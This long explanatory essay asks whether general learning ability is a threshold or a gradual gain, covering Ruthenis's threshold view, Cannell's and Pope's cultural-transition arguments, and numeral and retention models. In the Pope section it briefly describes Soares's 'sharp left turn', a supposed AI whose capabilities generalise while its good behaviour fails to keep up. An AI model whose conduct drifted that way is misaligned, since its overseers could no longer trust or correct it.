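# Is general learning ability a distinct transition in capability?

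## What general learning ability means and what would count as a transition

General learning ability is the ability to become competent at tasks for which neither inborn design nor earlier training prepared the learner. A beaver builds dams by instinct and a chess program can only play chess, but a person starts life unable to do either and can learn both. Humans seem to have far more of this ability than any other animal. They have learned surgery, calculus, tax law and space flight, none of which existed while the human brain was evolving.

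Researchers in AI, psychology, anthropology and philosophy disagree about whether general learning ability is a single thing, and whether gaining it differed in kind from ordinary improvement. Some of this disagreement is factual, but much of it is about how words are used. For example, two people can accept the same findings about chimpanzees and still disagree about whether humans are "general", because one means "able to learn many things" and the other means "able to learn anything".

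A specific ability is competence at one task or a narrow family of tasks, such as playing chess or echolocation, which bats use to navigate by listening for echoes. Excelling at one is little evidence of what else a system can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* cites the usual example of a pocket calculator, which beats every human at sums but has no general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an excellent score on one type of task, even an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad capacity, and that a few strange errors do not by themselves prove that breadth is missing.

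General learning ability is about what a system can learn to do, which may be very different from what it can do now. A newborn, for example, can do almost nothing but can learn an enormous amount. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) uses this contrast to sort definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some definitions require a system to do tasks without further learning, and others require it to be able to learn them. The definitions also differ in whether they cover everything, everything important, everything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. "General" can therefore mean at least eight things, even among people who agree on the facts.

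"Learning" can mean two things for an AI system. In-context learning is improvement at a task from examples in a trained model's input. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change, so the improvement is lost when the input is removed. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without loss of what the system learned before. Human learning normally combines the two, so a person who picks up chess on Monday can still play on Friday.

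A meta-ability is an ability to obtain new abilities. General learning ability is the most obvious example, but the term also covers more modest ones such as reading, which lets anyone with the right books learn cookery, law or chemistry. A population can also have a meta-ability. A country with universities and libraries keeps acquiring abilities that none of its citizens had, and would do so even if none of them were unusually good learners.

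### Three questions that often run together

Someone who learns chess, carpentry and Portuguese may have used one general learning mechanism three times, or separate mechanisms for spatial reasoning, hand movements and speech that look like one ability from outside. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* frames this as a choice between two hypotheses about brain design: that the brain is a general-purpose learner, or that it is a collection of parts that evolution shaped for particular jobs, a view known as evolved modularity.

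The g factor, which people often bring into this argument, is a statistical factor that captures how far scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Psychologists mostly compute it by comparing humans with other humans, so it would not explain the gap at issue here, between humans and everything else.

A separate question is whether the capacity arrives at a threshold or by degrees. This sounds like a plain either-or and isn't, because a cause that changes smoothly can have an effect that changes abruptly. Take a way of making rope, and suppose that everyone who knows it teaches it to R other people on average. Starting from one inventor, the expected number of people who ever know the technique is

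1 + R + R² + R³ + …

which equals 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1. At R = 0.5 the total is two people. At 0.8 it is five, and at 0.9 it is ten. At R = 1 the sum has no limit. Nothing special happened to the teaching between 0.9 and 1; it got slightly better, as it had at every earlier step.

A commenter on Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* (2023) used this series to illustrate general intelligence, with a steadily rising quantity producing growing returns at first and then a sudden break. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* describes a similar threshold for culture, where the important event is cultural replicators (ideas and practices that spread by copying) crossing R > 1. A writer who says "by degrees" and one who says "threshold" may therefore be describing the cause and the outcome of the same process.

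It also matters whether the capacity belongs to the individual brain or to a population that shares knowledge. In cumulative culture, each generation inherits knowledge and technique, improves them and passes them on. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as a population-level process that produces things no one could invent alone, such as a smartphone. Researchers call the mechanism a ratchet, because a useful change, once others have copied it, tends to stay in place and serve as the starting point for the next one. If the human advantage comes from this process, a study of one brain in isolation will miss it.

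Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A single general capacity could grow by degrees as memory and attention improved. Many specialised abilities could cross a threshold together if language, imitation and patience were each useful only once all three were present. And the capacity could belong to the population but depend on some feature that each brain needs in order to take part.

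General learning ability also differs from human-level performance. A mind could in principle learn a very wide range of tasks and still be worse than a person at most of them. People tend to confuse the two because humans are the only clear example of general learning ability.

### What separates a transition from a large improvement

A transition here means gaining something previously absent that changes how capability grows, whereas a large improvement only raises the level of capability. The history of written numbers includes examples of both.

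The ancient Greeks wrote numbers with 27 letters: nine for the units, nine for the tens and nine for the hundreds. With only those letters, the largest number you can write is 999. Nine more signs for the thousands would raise the limit to 9,999, and in general k sets of nine signs reach 10ᵏ − 1. Each new set raises the limit about tenfold, but there is still a largest number however many sets you add.

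Archimedes' system for naming large numbers must be one of the biggest improvements of this sort. In the third century BC, he extended the Greek number names, which ran up to a hundred million, by adding tiers of larger units until he reached a one followed by eighty quadrillion zeros. His system still had a largest number, and to go further, someone would have had to coin a name for the next tier.

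In a positional system, a digit's place determines whether it counts units, tens or hundreds, so the ten digits 0 to 9 can write every whole number up to 10ⁿ − 1 in n places. The formula is the same as for the Greek letters, but raising k there meant inventing nine more signs that every reader had to learn, while raising n only requires writing another digit. Positional notation therefore had no largest number from the start. As Fourmilab notes in a review of a book by the physicist David Deutsch, it needs no new symbols for numbers larger than any that people have met so far. This is fairly unusual. In *Numerical Notation*, the anthropologist Chrisomalis compares about a hundred historical systems and finds that most of them, unlike Western numerals, do not extend without limit. He adds that the spoken number words of every language also run out at some point.

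Tally marks are very simple, yet they can represent any whole number, just as positional notation can. But writing a million takes a million tally marks and only seven decimal digits. Positional notation kept large numbers short enough for a person to write down. The absence of an upper limit can be nearly worthless without that kind of efficiency, so anyone who cites it as evidence of a transition should also state how much effort it takes to reach higher levels.

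A system is universal for a class if it covers every case in that class, and no system is universal for everything. Positional notation is universal for the whole numbers, but digits alone can't represent one half. Adding a fraction bar makes it possible to represent every fraction, but not the square root of two. A phonetic alphabet can spell any word made from the sounds it has letters for, including words nobody has coined yet, but it can't represent other sounds. A universal computer can run any program given enough memory and time, though no physical machine has unlimited amounts of either.

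Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, from general intelligence, the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, appears to use "general intelligence" in this second sense. The two abilities are very different. A statement such as "humans are universal" has no definite meaning until its author specifies which tasks it covers and how much time and memory are allowed.

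The phrase "how capability grows" can be made more exact with the idea of a regime, a period in which capability grows by one mechanism and follows one growth equation. Imagine a species whose members each learn an amount g in a lifetime and take all of it to the grave. The knowledge of an adult in generation n is

Kₙ = g

for every n. Longer lives or larger brains would raise g, perhaps by a lot, and the equation would keep its form. Now imagine a species in which each generation inherits everything its parents knew and adds g of its own:

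Kₙ = n × g

Even if the species without inheritance has ten times the learning ability, the species with inheritance overtakes it in the eleventh generation, and the gap keeps widening. The model is a toy, since real inheritance loses some of what was learned and what a generation adds may depend on what it received. But it shows why a tenfold improvement in learning ability can matter less than a change in the equation for how knowledge grows.

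A weakness of this definition is that what counts as a transition depends on how finely one describes the mechanism. On a coarse description, writing, printing and the internet all carry knowledge between minds with less loss, so they are improvements within a single regime. On a finer one, each changed who could learn from whom and how fast, which might well count as a new equation. No neutral rule settles how fine the description should be. The best safeguard is to ask anyone who claims a transition to write down the equations before and after it.

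Growth without inheritance stops because each death resets it, but growth with inheritance can also stop. Suppose generations of travellers improve a path between two villages. Each generation cuts off a bend, until the path is straight and there is nothing left to improve. This process is cumulative but not open-ended, because an open-ended process keeps producing new results without reaching a built-in stopping point. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that recent work has begun to discuss human culture in terms of open-endedness, partly because researchers have never agreed on what makes a culture cumulative.

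### General algorithm or general data

Two formulas for general intelligence recur in the debate, usually without anyone writing them out:

general intelligence = (general learning algorithm) + data

general intelligence = (learning algorithm) + (general data)

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns experience into competence. Under the general-algorithm formula, generality comes from the learner, and humans have an unusually good procedure that would get something useful from almost any experience. Under the general-data formula, the human procedure is fairly ordinary, and generality comes from what humans feed into it: language, schooling, tools, and thousands of years of other people's solutions.

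People who emphasize the learning algorithm see the Moon landings as a case of a brain that evolved in Africa solving a problem far outside anything its ancestors faced. People who emphasize the data point out that those who solved it had studied mathematics and engineering that others had worked out, and that the project relied on specialists who had already built rockets.

The two formulas give different predictions when only one ingredient changes. A chimpanzee given a full human education should learn a great deal if the data matter most, but stall early if the algorithm does. A human raised without knowledge passed down from other people should still be a formidable problem-solver under the general-algorithm formula, but much closer to a clever ape under the general-data formula. Capability may well be a product of the two ingredients, in which case it makes little sense to ask for the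 share of each, just as it makes little sense to ask how much of a field's area is due to its width.

The general-algorithm formula mostly corresponds to the individual and the general-data formula to the population, because very general data usually takes many people to produce. But an individual can supply some of their own data. A mathematician working alone, for example, can generate new problems and learn from working through them.

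Four positions on the transition reflect these choices. Ruthenis holds that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, argues that the transition was cultural, that it came when language joined human brains into networks that keep what their members learn, and that it can happen only once. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans have a general ability in any meaningful sense and see them as specialists who adapt very well within the range of tasks evolution equipped them for. Other writers accept that humans gained something new and expect further gains of comparable importance, for example in minds that can enlarge, rewire or copy themselves.

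## The view that general intelligence is a threshold a system either crosses or does not

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about keeping advanced AI under human control, argued for a threshold in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* (May 2023). He holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that gaining it changes how the system works inside as well as how much it can do. He thinks this belief explains why Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and some other researchers expect AI capabilities to jump, but he warns that they may not accept his way of putting it.

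### From universal computers to universal minds

The argument starts with Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program given enough time and memory. A system either has this ability or lacks it, so at least one important capability is all-or-nothing. Ruthenis also cites probability theory, where a few reasonable requirements for reasoning under uncertainty lead to the standard rules of probability. This suggests to him that there is sometimes only one way to do a thing well. He offers both as analogies, which make a threshold in intelligence seem less odd but aren't evidence that one exists.

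Ruthenis then claims that human thought is itself Turing-complete, because people can model any mathematical object. When something has too many parts to keep in mind, they replace the parts with an abstraction. A chess player groups a long series of moves into a strategy, and an economist treats a mass of traders as a market. Each abstraction has its own rules, which people can also learn. Someone who knew all of grammar, for example, would still have to learn how stories work. Ruthenis concludes that if mathematics can in principle describe everything in the world, people can come to understand anything in it. He grants that some systems are too complicated for one person to hold in mind, but he regards this as a quantitative limit, which pen and paper can ease.

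He also argues that any capable agent would need this ability. An agent's mind is only part of the world, so it can't hold a full copy of the world and has to rely on summaries. Such summaries can work, since you can predict the flight of a ball without knowing about its atoms. But knowing the rules at one level does little to help you predict the rules at the next, whether the subject is chemistry, biology or geopolitics. Ruthenis concludes that an agent must be able to model any kind of object.

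This last step seems too strong, because a beaver is also much smaller than the world and manages with a few abstractions that suit rivers and trees. The argument shows at most that an agent needs a universal way of modelling if it has to cope with every environment, and most agents have to cope with only one.

In the comments under the essay, Ruthenis separates general intelligence from Turing-completeness. A mind needs both a way to build models of new things and a planning procedure that can use whatever models it builds, and he reserves the term "general intelligence" for the planner. An animal that finds a strange fruit tastes it, and so learns what the fruit is and whether to eat it again. A person who has lost all memory of noughts and crosses might hear the rules, get an hour to think, and then play a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects the person to win easily, mainly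 because they would see straight away from the rules that the centre square is a good one to take, and less because they had spent the hour playing practice games in their head.

This claim is more useful than the one about universality because it identifies something a learner does, namely deriving a strategy from a description without practice. The commenter cfoster0 doubted that this ability separates humans from animals. Nobody can explain the rules of a game to a chimpanzee, so a chimpanzee could have the same planner and never get the chance to show it.

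### A mechanism that forms before its effects show

Ruthenis distinguishes when general intelligence forms in a system from the later point when anyone can see the difference. A newly formed general component might have very little computing power. The rest of the mind might seldom use it or might override it with instinct, as happens in people, and the mind might not yet be good at directing it. Humans, for example, had brains of modern size for many thousands of years before they built civilisations.

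On this account, a slow rise in visible capability is no evidence against a threshold. This answers an obvious objection but makes the theory much harder to test. Ruthenis himself stresses that behaviour alone can't distinguish a weak general system from a very advanced system without generality, since the older machinery would still produce nearly all of that behaviour in both.

Ruthenis expects the delay to be much shorter in AI than it was in humans. Language models already have enormous computing power and knowledge. If a general component formed inside one, it might gain use of both within a few training steps, and the model would go from no general intelligence to far more than any human has. A commenter asked why it couldn't stop at or below the human level, since nearly all humans supposedly have the same component and can't take over the world. Ruthenis answered that humans are limited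 by the size of their brains and their inability to rewrite their own instincts, and that an AI system has no reason to have exactly those limits. This is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect a system to pass through the human range quickly.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had long used an argument from biology. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about six or seven million years ago. Their brains have the same main parts, though the human brain is about three times as large. Yet humans have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts. If such a modest change in the brain made such a large difference in what each species can do, general intelligence may depend on a few ingredients, the last of which matters far more than the earlier ones.

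The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for being useful, so their failure to do any engineering is weak evidence of what a mind of similar power could do if it were designed for engineering. In an interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, he suggested that a mind only as smart as a crow, but built for science and technology, might well outcompete humans at both. Because AI developers do select for usefulness, Christiano expects useful reasoning to appear in AI well before the human level and to improve fairly continuously from there.

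People at MIRI accept his premise that evolution put little effort into general intelligence. They add that humans probably aren't well designed for science either, which makes "human-level" a poor reference point. But they disagree with him about whether the path to capable AI consists of a few large steps or many small ones that look smooth from a distance.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell lists four abilities that he thinks AI still needs: understanding language as people do, learning cumulatively, discovering new kinds of action, and managing its own mental activity. Suppose a system is good at the first three but mediocre at the fourth. Christiano would expect it to be reasonably capable compared with a system that is good at all four. On the threshold view, it would be much less capable, because the abilities are useful only in combination.

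The chimpanzee comparison can't settle this. It is a single case, and it compares what human societies have achieved to what chimpanzees do with hardly any inherited knowledge. Cfoster0 thinks language and culture account for the whole difference. Ruthenis thinks that explanation is compatible with his own because no species could have language and culture without general intelligence, but this assumes the point in dispute.

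### Generality that comes in degrees

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends a milder position. Its page *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* argues that generality is real but "admits of degrees", and that humans don't have all of it. No unaided person can learn to play chess as well as the best programs within the time limits of a game. Programs also differ in generality. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't even play draughts. The methods behind AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, also worked very well for chess and Atari video games, but they weren't enough for a program to drive to a shop and buy milk.

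The same page describes two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the route from her house to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can get anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, or even plan the streets of another town. Even a different kind of learning can come in degrees, since a map can cover half of the town or leave out the side streets. The idea of a threshold is tempting because Beth's learning looks different in kind from Alice's. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that nobody has a formal theory of generality or a way to measure it across environments.

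Ruthenis thinks his difference from Yudkowsky on this point is mostly verbal. He asks the reader to imagine an AI system that can rewrite any of its own mental routines, and an overseer program that deletes any routine for flawless programming whenever one appears. The combined system can do less than the AI could alone, but its algorithm for general intelligence is unchanged. So minds can vary in generality even though each either has the algorithm or lacks it. This makes the two positions compatible, but the threshold now belongs to an algorithm that nobody has identified, and almost any spread of abilities among minds would be consistent with such a threshold.

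### A threshold that may be very low

Cfoster0's main objection comes from taking the computer analogy more seriously than Ruthenis does. Turing-completeness is extremely easy to achieve. Some machines with only one instruction have it, and so does Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Once a system has it, further improvement comes from more memory and better programs, and there is no higher threshold of the same kind. If intelligence works like this, the simple recurrent neural networks of 1995 may already have had everything that matters, and no great jump lies ahead.

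Ruthenis replied that if something so simple were enough, programmers would have found the algorithm last century and would be using it for everything from calculators to image recognition. He thinks general intelligence is useful only to a system that already has a rich model of the world and many learned rules of thumb, which the networks of 1995 lacked. Cfoster0 answered that a low threshold doesn't make the abilities beyond it easy to achieve, because even with a universal computer, somebody still has to find the right program.

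Cfoster0 also brought up AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of its surroundings. It is as general as a planner can be, but practical approximations of it haven't brought comparable gains. Cfoster0's argument seems stronger, because if a fully general planner can be nearly useless for lack of resources and knowledge, then these explain more of the difference between minds than generality does.

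Another commenter tried to apply the yes-or-no definition to real minds and kept getting unsatisfying answers. Humans seemed to lack general intelligence under a demanding definition, while most animals and language models seemed to have it under an easier one.

### A threshold at which nothing jumps

Someone can also accept the threshold but deny that anything dramatic happens there. One of the commenters agreed that universality is binary, but expected the underlying quantities, such as the complexity and generality of what a system has learned, to grow smoothly. Learning a foreign language works a bit like this. A student of Portuguese crosses a real threshold when they know enough words for a native speaker to explain any other word to them in Portuguese. They no longer need a bilingual dictionary, though they know hardly any more words than they did the day before.

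Ruthenis answered that universality makes a system self-sustaining. Until a system crosses the threshold, something outside it has to correct it whenever it enters unfamiliar territory. Afterwards, it can keep building new ideas on its earlier ones without help, much as the student can now learn from any Portuguese book. The commenter granted that this might start a new feedback loop, but asked why it should be much more powerful than the loops AI development already has, such as AI systems helping researchers to build better AI systems.

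Ruthenis suggested that existing data may already contain the answers to many scientific questions, in which case a fast enough reasoner could find them without waiting for experiments. His example was protein folding, where AI had outdone the best methods people had worked out by hand. This is a strange example for him to choose because, although it shows that the data held more than people had extracted, he himself describes the systems that extracted it as narrow.

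The commenter remarked that they were by then discussing a jump in the rate of growth rather than in capability. This is a considerably weaker claim than saying that a system suddenly becomes far more able. A jump in the growth rate would still be a transition in how capability grows, and the commenter accepted that a large enough one would have much the same consequences.

### What Ruthenis would expect to see if he were wrong

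Cfoster0 asked what the world would look like if no sharp threshold existed. Ruthenis said he would expect animals to have much more varied minds, people to be worse at applying what they learn to new areas, and the world to be harder to understand. Octopuses, for example, would often do things that worked for reasons people could never grasp. He thinks people can in fact always work out why an animal does what it does. He would also expect parts of nature to be permanently beyond human understanding, and he sees no sign of any.

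He deserves credit for committing to predictions like these, but the evidence for them is weak. One reader replied that we don't know what we don't know. If some pattern in octopus behaviour were beyond human understanding, biologists would probably attribute it to chance or instinct rather than list it as a mystery. Cfoster0 also pointed out that the world was largely incomprehensible to early humans. People came to understand it over a very long time by pooling observations and building instruments, which looks more like accumulated work than crossing a mental threshold.

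### Language models as a tree of ready-made modules

If you tell a language model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask it for 3 plus vulpnftj, it will answer 2, although that word almost certainly never appeared as a variable in its training data. Ruthenis explains this by supposing that the model contains a ready-made module for arithmetic, with one empty slot for a variable's name and another for its value. The model fills the slots and runs the module. In this account, the modules form a tree. The arithmetic module is below a more abstract one for solving equations, which has slots for the type of equation, and that module is below one for mathematical reasoning in general. Other branches deal with philosophy, physics or literary analysis.

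Modules can also combine. A model asked to ponder the meaning of life as Genghis Khan can put together what it knows about the man, thirteenth-century thought and how to write a monologue. There are so many combinations that the model has a sensible response to almost anything. But on this account it can't build new modules outside training. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person already has, from fluid intelligence, the ability to work out unfamiliar problems. In 2023, Ruthenis wrote that language models had a vast amount of crystallised intelligence and no fluid intelligence. He put the chance that he was wrong about GPT-4 at under 2%.

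He concedes that a tall enough tree might be all that general intelligence requires. There may be a limited number of truly different kinds of problem, and a model with modules for all of them would be general for every practical purpose. But he thinks training a model to that point would be far too expensive, a little like writing out a table of every possible question with its answer. The disagreement is therefore partly about cost, and cheaper or better training could prove him wrong by producing general intelligence without any threshold.

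Several readers objected that in-context learning already looks like fluid intelligence. One of them predicted that good tests would find a modest amount of it in existing models and steadily more in later ones. Ruthenis agreed that tests would help but noted that they could easily mislead. If a model wins at a new game, the game may just resemble others it knows. He also considered training a model on everything written up to a certain date and asking it for later discoveries. If the discoveries came soon after that date, the model might succeed just by combining known ideas from distant fields, since it has read far more than any scientist. Most people would also fail to make discoveries that came much later. His best suggestion was to take an obscure branch of mathematics, remove its recent history from the training data, and lead the model through the missing discoveries in small steps,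 so that it could reach the end only by reusing its own new ideas.

### The argument since 2025

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Ruthenis repeated his claim that language models lack even the beginnings of general intelligence. If the models had any, he argued, the crude agent programs that people built around them in early 2023 would have brought it out. He described a model as competent at scattered tasks and others close to them, so it can do one task and fail at another that any person would find equally easy. He forecast that successors up to GPT-6 would bring subtle improvements and nothing transformative. But if AI solved mathematics, he said, he couldn't estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might fail.

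In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel interpret the same uneven profile differently. They argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar in people, and they reject the idea that intelligence advances along a single line. If they are right, it may be a mistake to ask which side of one threshold a model is on.

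When a reader asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, he pointed to a list of observations. A critic objected that any system that satisfied the list would practically be AGI already, so it offered no earlier warning signs. Another reader defended Ruthenis by arguing that AI has often succeeded at tasks, such as chess, that people had wrongly thought would require general intelligence. This reader concluded that nobody may be able to tell that AGI is close until the last moment.

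*4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, a 2025 forum post, takes a similar view and compares language models to sleepwalkers. They seem to respond to a blend of familiar problems instead of the one in front of them, which would explain why capable models miscounted the letters in "strawberry" or fell for altered versions of well-known riddles. By its own rough estimate, the post gives a 5% chance that the leading models are already generally intelligent and a 10% chance that they will suddenly "wake up" as developers improve them. It gives another 5% chance that models will never wake up but will still automate research on language models, and an 80% chance that they will do neither.

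Other writers have noticed that much of the progress still comes from people adding abilities one at a time. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, and argues that this would be pointless if the models were about to start learning on the job as people do. *Large Language Models Are General But Not That General* also calls the process piecemeal, but maintains that the models are more general than any earlier technology. The writer Robin Sloan goes further and says AGI has arrived. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he contrasts language models with earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo. Developers trained language models for a purpose too, he says, but the scale of the training opened up a vast range of other uses.

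Part of this dispute concerns agency, the capacity to pursue goals on one's own. Ruthenis treats agency as inseparable from general intelligence because he thinks every step of general reasoning aims at some outcome. Some who say that AGI is already here treat the two as separate, so a model without agency could count as generally intelligent for them but not for Ruthenis. A contributor to the discussion at Daily Nous objects that they haven't shown that general intelligence is possible without agency.

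The strongest challenge to Ruthenis's position comes from mathematics. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that language models produced two significant solutions within a month to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For one of them, Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* describes another case, the problem of arranging points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart. Erdős had thought that one construction was essentially the best, but an AI company's internal model found a better one.

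In 2023, Ruthenis counted the absence of scientific breakthroughs as some evidence for his account of language models, and that evidence is now much weaker. His forecast of only subtle improvements has also fared badly, at least in mathematics. But these results are still compatible with the tree of modules. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, finds that the systems are mostly reusing techniques from the existing literature, as the tree would lead one to expect. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* had already said that models might automate formal proof without general intelligence, and that the real test would be inventing something like probability theory or quantum mechanics. Very few people have ever passed that test, so failing it would not show that a model lacks something all humans have.

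## The view that culture was the transition and that it happens only once

Some writers think that most of what looks like human generality comes from knowledge passed down through generations. They hold that the human brain is nothing special, and that humans became much more capable than other animals when they began to keep what earlier generations had learned. The people who invented probability theory and quantum mechanics, for example, had spent years studying older mathematics, and none of them could have invented these theories from scratch.

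Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on machine learning and neuroscience, made this case in April 2023 in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario Yudkowsky popularised, in which an AI system goes from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or hours. Cannell replies that something like this has already happened once, to humans, and that AI can't repeat it in the same way.

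### A billion seconds of experience

According to Cannell, the human brain is a standard primate brain, scaled up a bit and trained for longer, with no new feature. He estimates that human childhood gives the cortex perhaps twice as much time to learn. He thinks that without culture, humans would not be much smarter than apes.

A brain like this has a limited amount of experience to learn from, which Cannell puts at about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, for a human. A chimpanzee may spend its life learning where the fruit trees are, but nearly all of that knowledge is lost when it dies, and its offspring start again. A larger brain would learn more from the same amount of experience, but Cannell thinks human brains are already large enough for the returns to be diminishing.

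Language let each new mind train on a summary of what earlier minds had learned. For example, a child can be told in seconds that a mushroom is poisonous, which people first learned when someone died from eating it. The effective amount of training data then grows with the number of connected people and with time. Cannell calls this a metasystem transition, meaning that separate systems joined into a larger one with abilities of its own.

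He gives two reasons for thinking the transition can happen only once. First, a learner's knowledge either dies with the learner or enters a network that keeps it, and he sees no third possibility. Second, he compares the change to universality in computers, which has no level above it.

On this view, AI continues a process already under way. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they start out with the products of human culture. Cannell expects AI systems to differ from people mainly in running much faster and being potentially immortal, which would let them absorb knowledge indefinitely. He thinks these differences will transform the world, but by speeding up what humans already do.

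Cannell spends most of his post arguing that brains are already close to the best trade-offs available between speed, size and energy, which leaves little room for AI to become vastly better overnight. One reader pointed out that someone applying the same efficiency argument to apes would have predicted that humans couldn't become much more capable than apes. Another answered that culture accounts for the difference. That seems right, but it means that the efficiency argument can rule out a second takeoff only if nothing else could do what culture did.

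### Learning that died with the learner

In the same month, the AI researcher Quintin Pope published a related argument, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), in response to Nate Soares. Soares had predicted that an AI system's capabilities would at some point suddenly extend to many new fields while its good behaviour failed to keep up. He called this the sharp left turn and used human evolution as his main example. Pope accepts that human capabilities jumped, but he thinks they did so for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

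The reason is that natural selection adjusts a species' genes slightly once per generation, while every brain learns all the time. Pope assumes two brain updates per second and a generation of 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per person. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when people died. If culture saves even one part in 10,000, it preserves the equivalent of about 120,000 brain updates for every genetic update. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

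This estimate compares numbers of steps, and nobody has measured how much a brain learns in one update or a species in one generation. People also learn many of the same things, and a thousand children who learn to walk add nothing to what their community knows. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, culture would still be a thousand times faster than genes, so Pope's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure.

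In this account, the brains of human ancestors improved smoothly, but this made little difference until culture could preserve what those ancestors learned. Culture then let them use a capacity for learning they already had. Ruthenis reverses this order because he thinks no species could have had culture without general intelligence.

Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable store of wasted learning. To copy evolution, they would have to run enormous numbers of training runs, delete each trained model, and keep only a small change to the design. Instead, they put most of their computing power into one large run. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, so it didn't need much trial and error at full size. Pope also mentions an experimental method that, like evolution, placed a fast learning process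 inside a slower one. The fast process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the slow one, but later researchers cut almost all of that computation and got about the same performance.

Developers do train each new model from scratch, which looks wasteful. Pope's answer is that each leading model uses several times more computation than the one before. Suppose that the amount rises tenfold each time. All the earlier models together then used

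1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1000 + … = 1/9

of what the newest one used, so even perfect reuse would add only 11%. If the amount merely doubled each time, perfect reuse would double the total. Neither is anywhere near a factor of 100,000.

### Why partial transmission levels off

Some animals also pass on what they have learned, so Pope has to explain why their traditions didn't have the same effect. He thinks these traditions are saturated, meaning they already carry about as much as they can. Each generation gets a head start over what genes alone would provide, but that head start doesn't grow.

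A simple model shows how this can happen. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and neither Pope nor Cannell uses it. Let K be the knowledge a group has, measured in seconds of useful experience. Each generation keeps a fraction r of what it inherits. It also adds a fraction f of what its N members experience in lifetimes of a billion seconds:

K(next) = rK + fN × 10⁹ seconds

In a group of 1,000 people with f = 0.001, each generation adds a billion seconds, or one lifetime of experience. The stock stops growing when the group forgets as much as it adds, which happens when (1 − r)K equals one lifetime. If the group retains 90% of its knowledge, the stock levels off at 10 lifetimes. At 99% it levels off at 100, and at 100% it grows without limit. For a group that starts with nothing, the stock in lifetimes is as follows:

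| Generations | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 63 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

A species could therefore have a real and useful tradition that stopped growing long ago. Someone who watched for only ten generations could hardly tell a group that retains 99% of its knowledge each generation from one that retains all of it.

The model also has an awkward implication for humans. No society remembers everything, so r is always below 1, and every human culture should level off too. One way out is for knowledge to increase the population, for example by helping people find more food. Suppose that each lifetime of stored knowledge supports p people. With K now measured in lifetimes, N is equal to pK, and the equation becomes

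K(next) = (r + fp)K

At r = 0.9 and f = 0.001, the break-even point is 100 people per lifetime of knowledge. At 90, the stock of knowledge shrinks by 1% per generation, and at 110 it grows by 1%. A slight improvement in memory, teaching or food supply could therefore turn slow decline into unlimited growth, even though the group still forgets a tenth of what it knows each generation.

Cannell gives a similar account of the human transition, in which civilisation became possible when people passed on enough new knowledge to make up for what was lost through death. If he is right, there may have been a real threshold even if no single ability crossed one.

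### Why other species did not take off

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which prompted several critics to respond. One of them, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, objected to its biology. He argued that passing on what one has learned is so useful that ways to do it have evolved many times. Animals teach their young, and the young imitate their parents. Parents also leave their offspring useful microbes and altered surroundings, such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Kulveit regards these as a high-capacity channel for copying behaviour. He finds it suspicious that such an enormous gain would have gone unused if such channels already existed.

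The neurons alone don't show how much useful knowledge monkeys pass on. But if transmission is so common, why did only one species rapidly become more capable?

Pope answered that the other channels were saturated, and that humans are a clear outlier in how much they can transmit. He added that wasted learning was only one condition for a takeoff, and that others might include paying enough attention to others of the same species and not living entirely in water. Kulveit complained that the theory was becoming harder to refute and less informative about AI. He asked whether the energy in firewood would also count as the missing ingredient if any unused resource can.

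Kulveit has a point, because saturation only describes what happened. In the retention model, saturation means that r stayed too low in other species, but the model doesn't explain why r would have been higher in humans.

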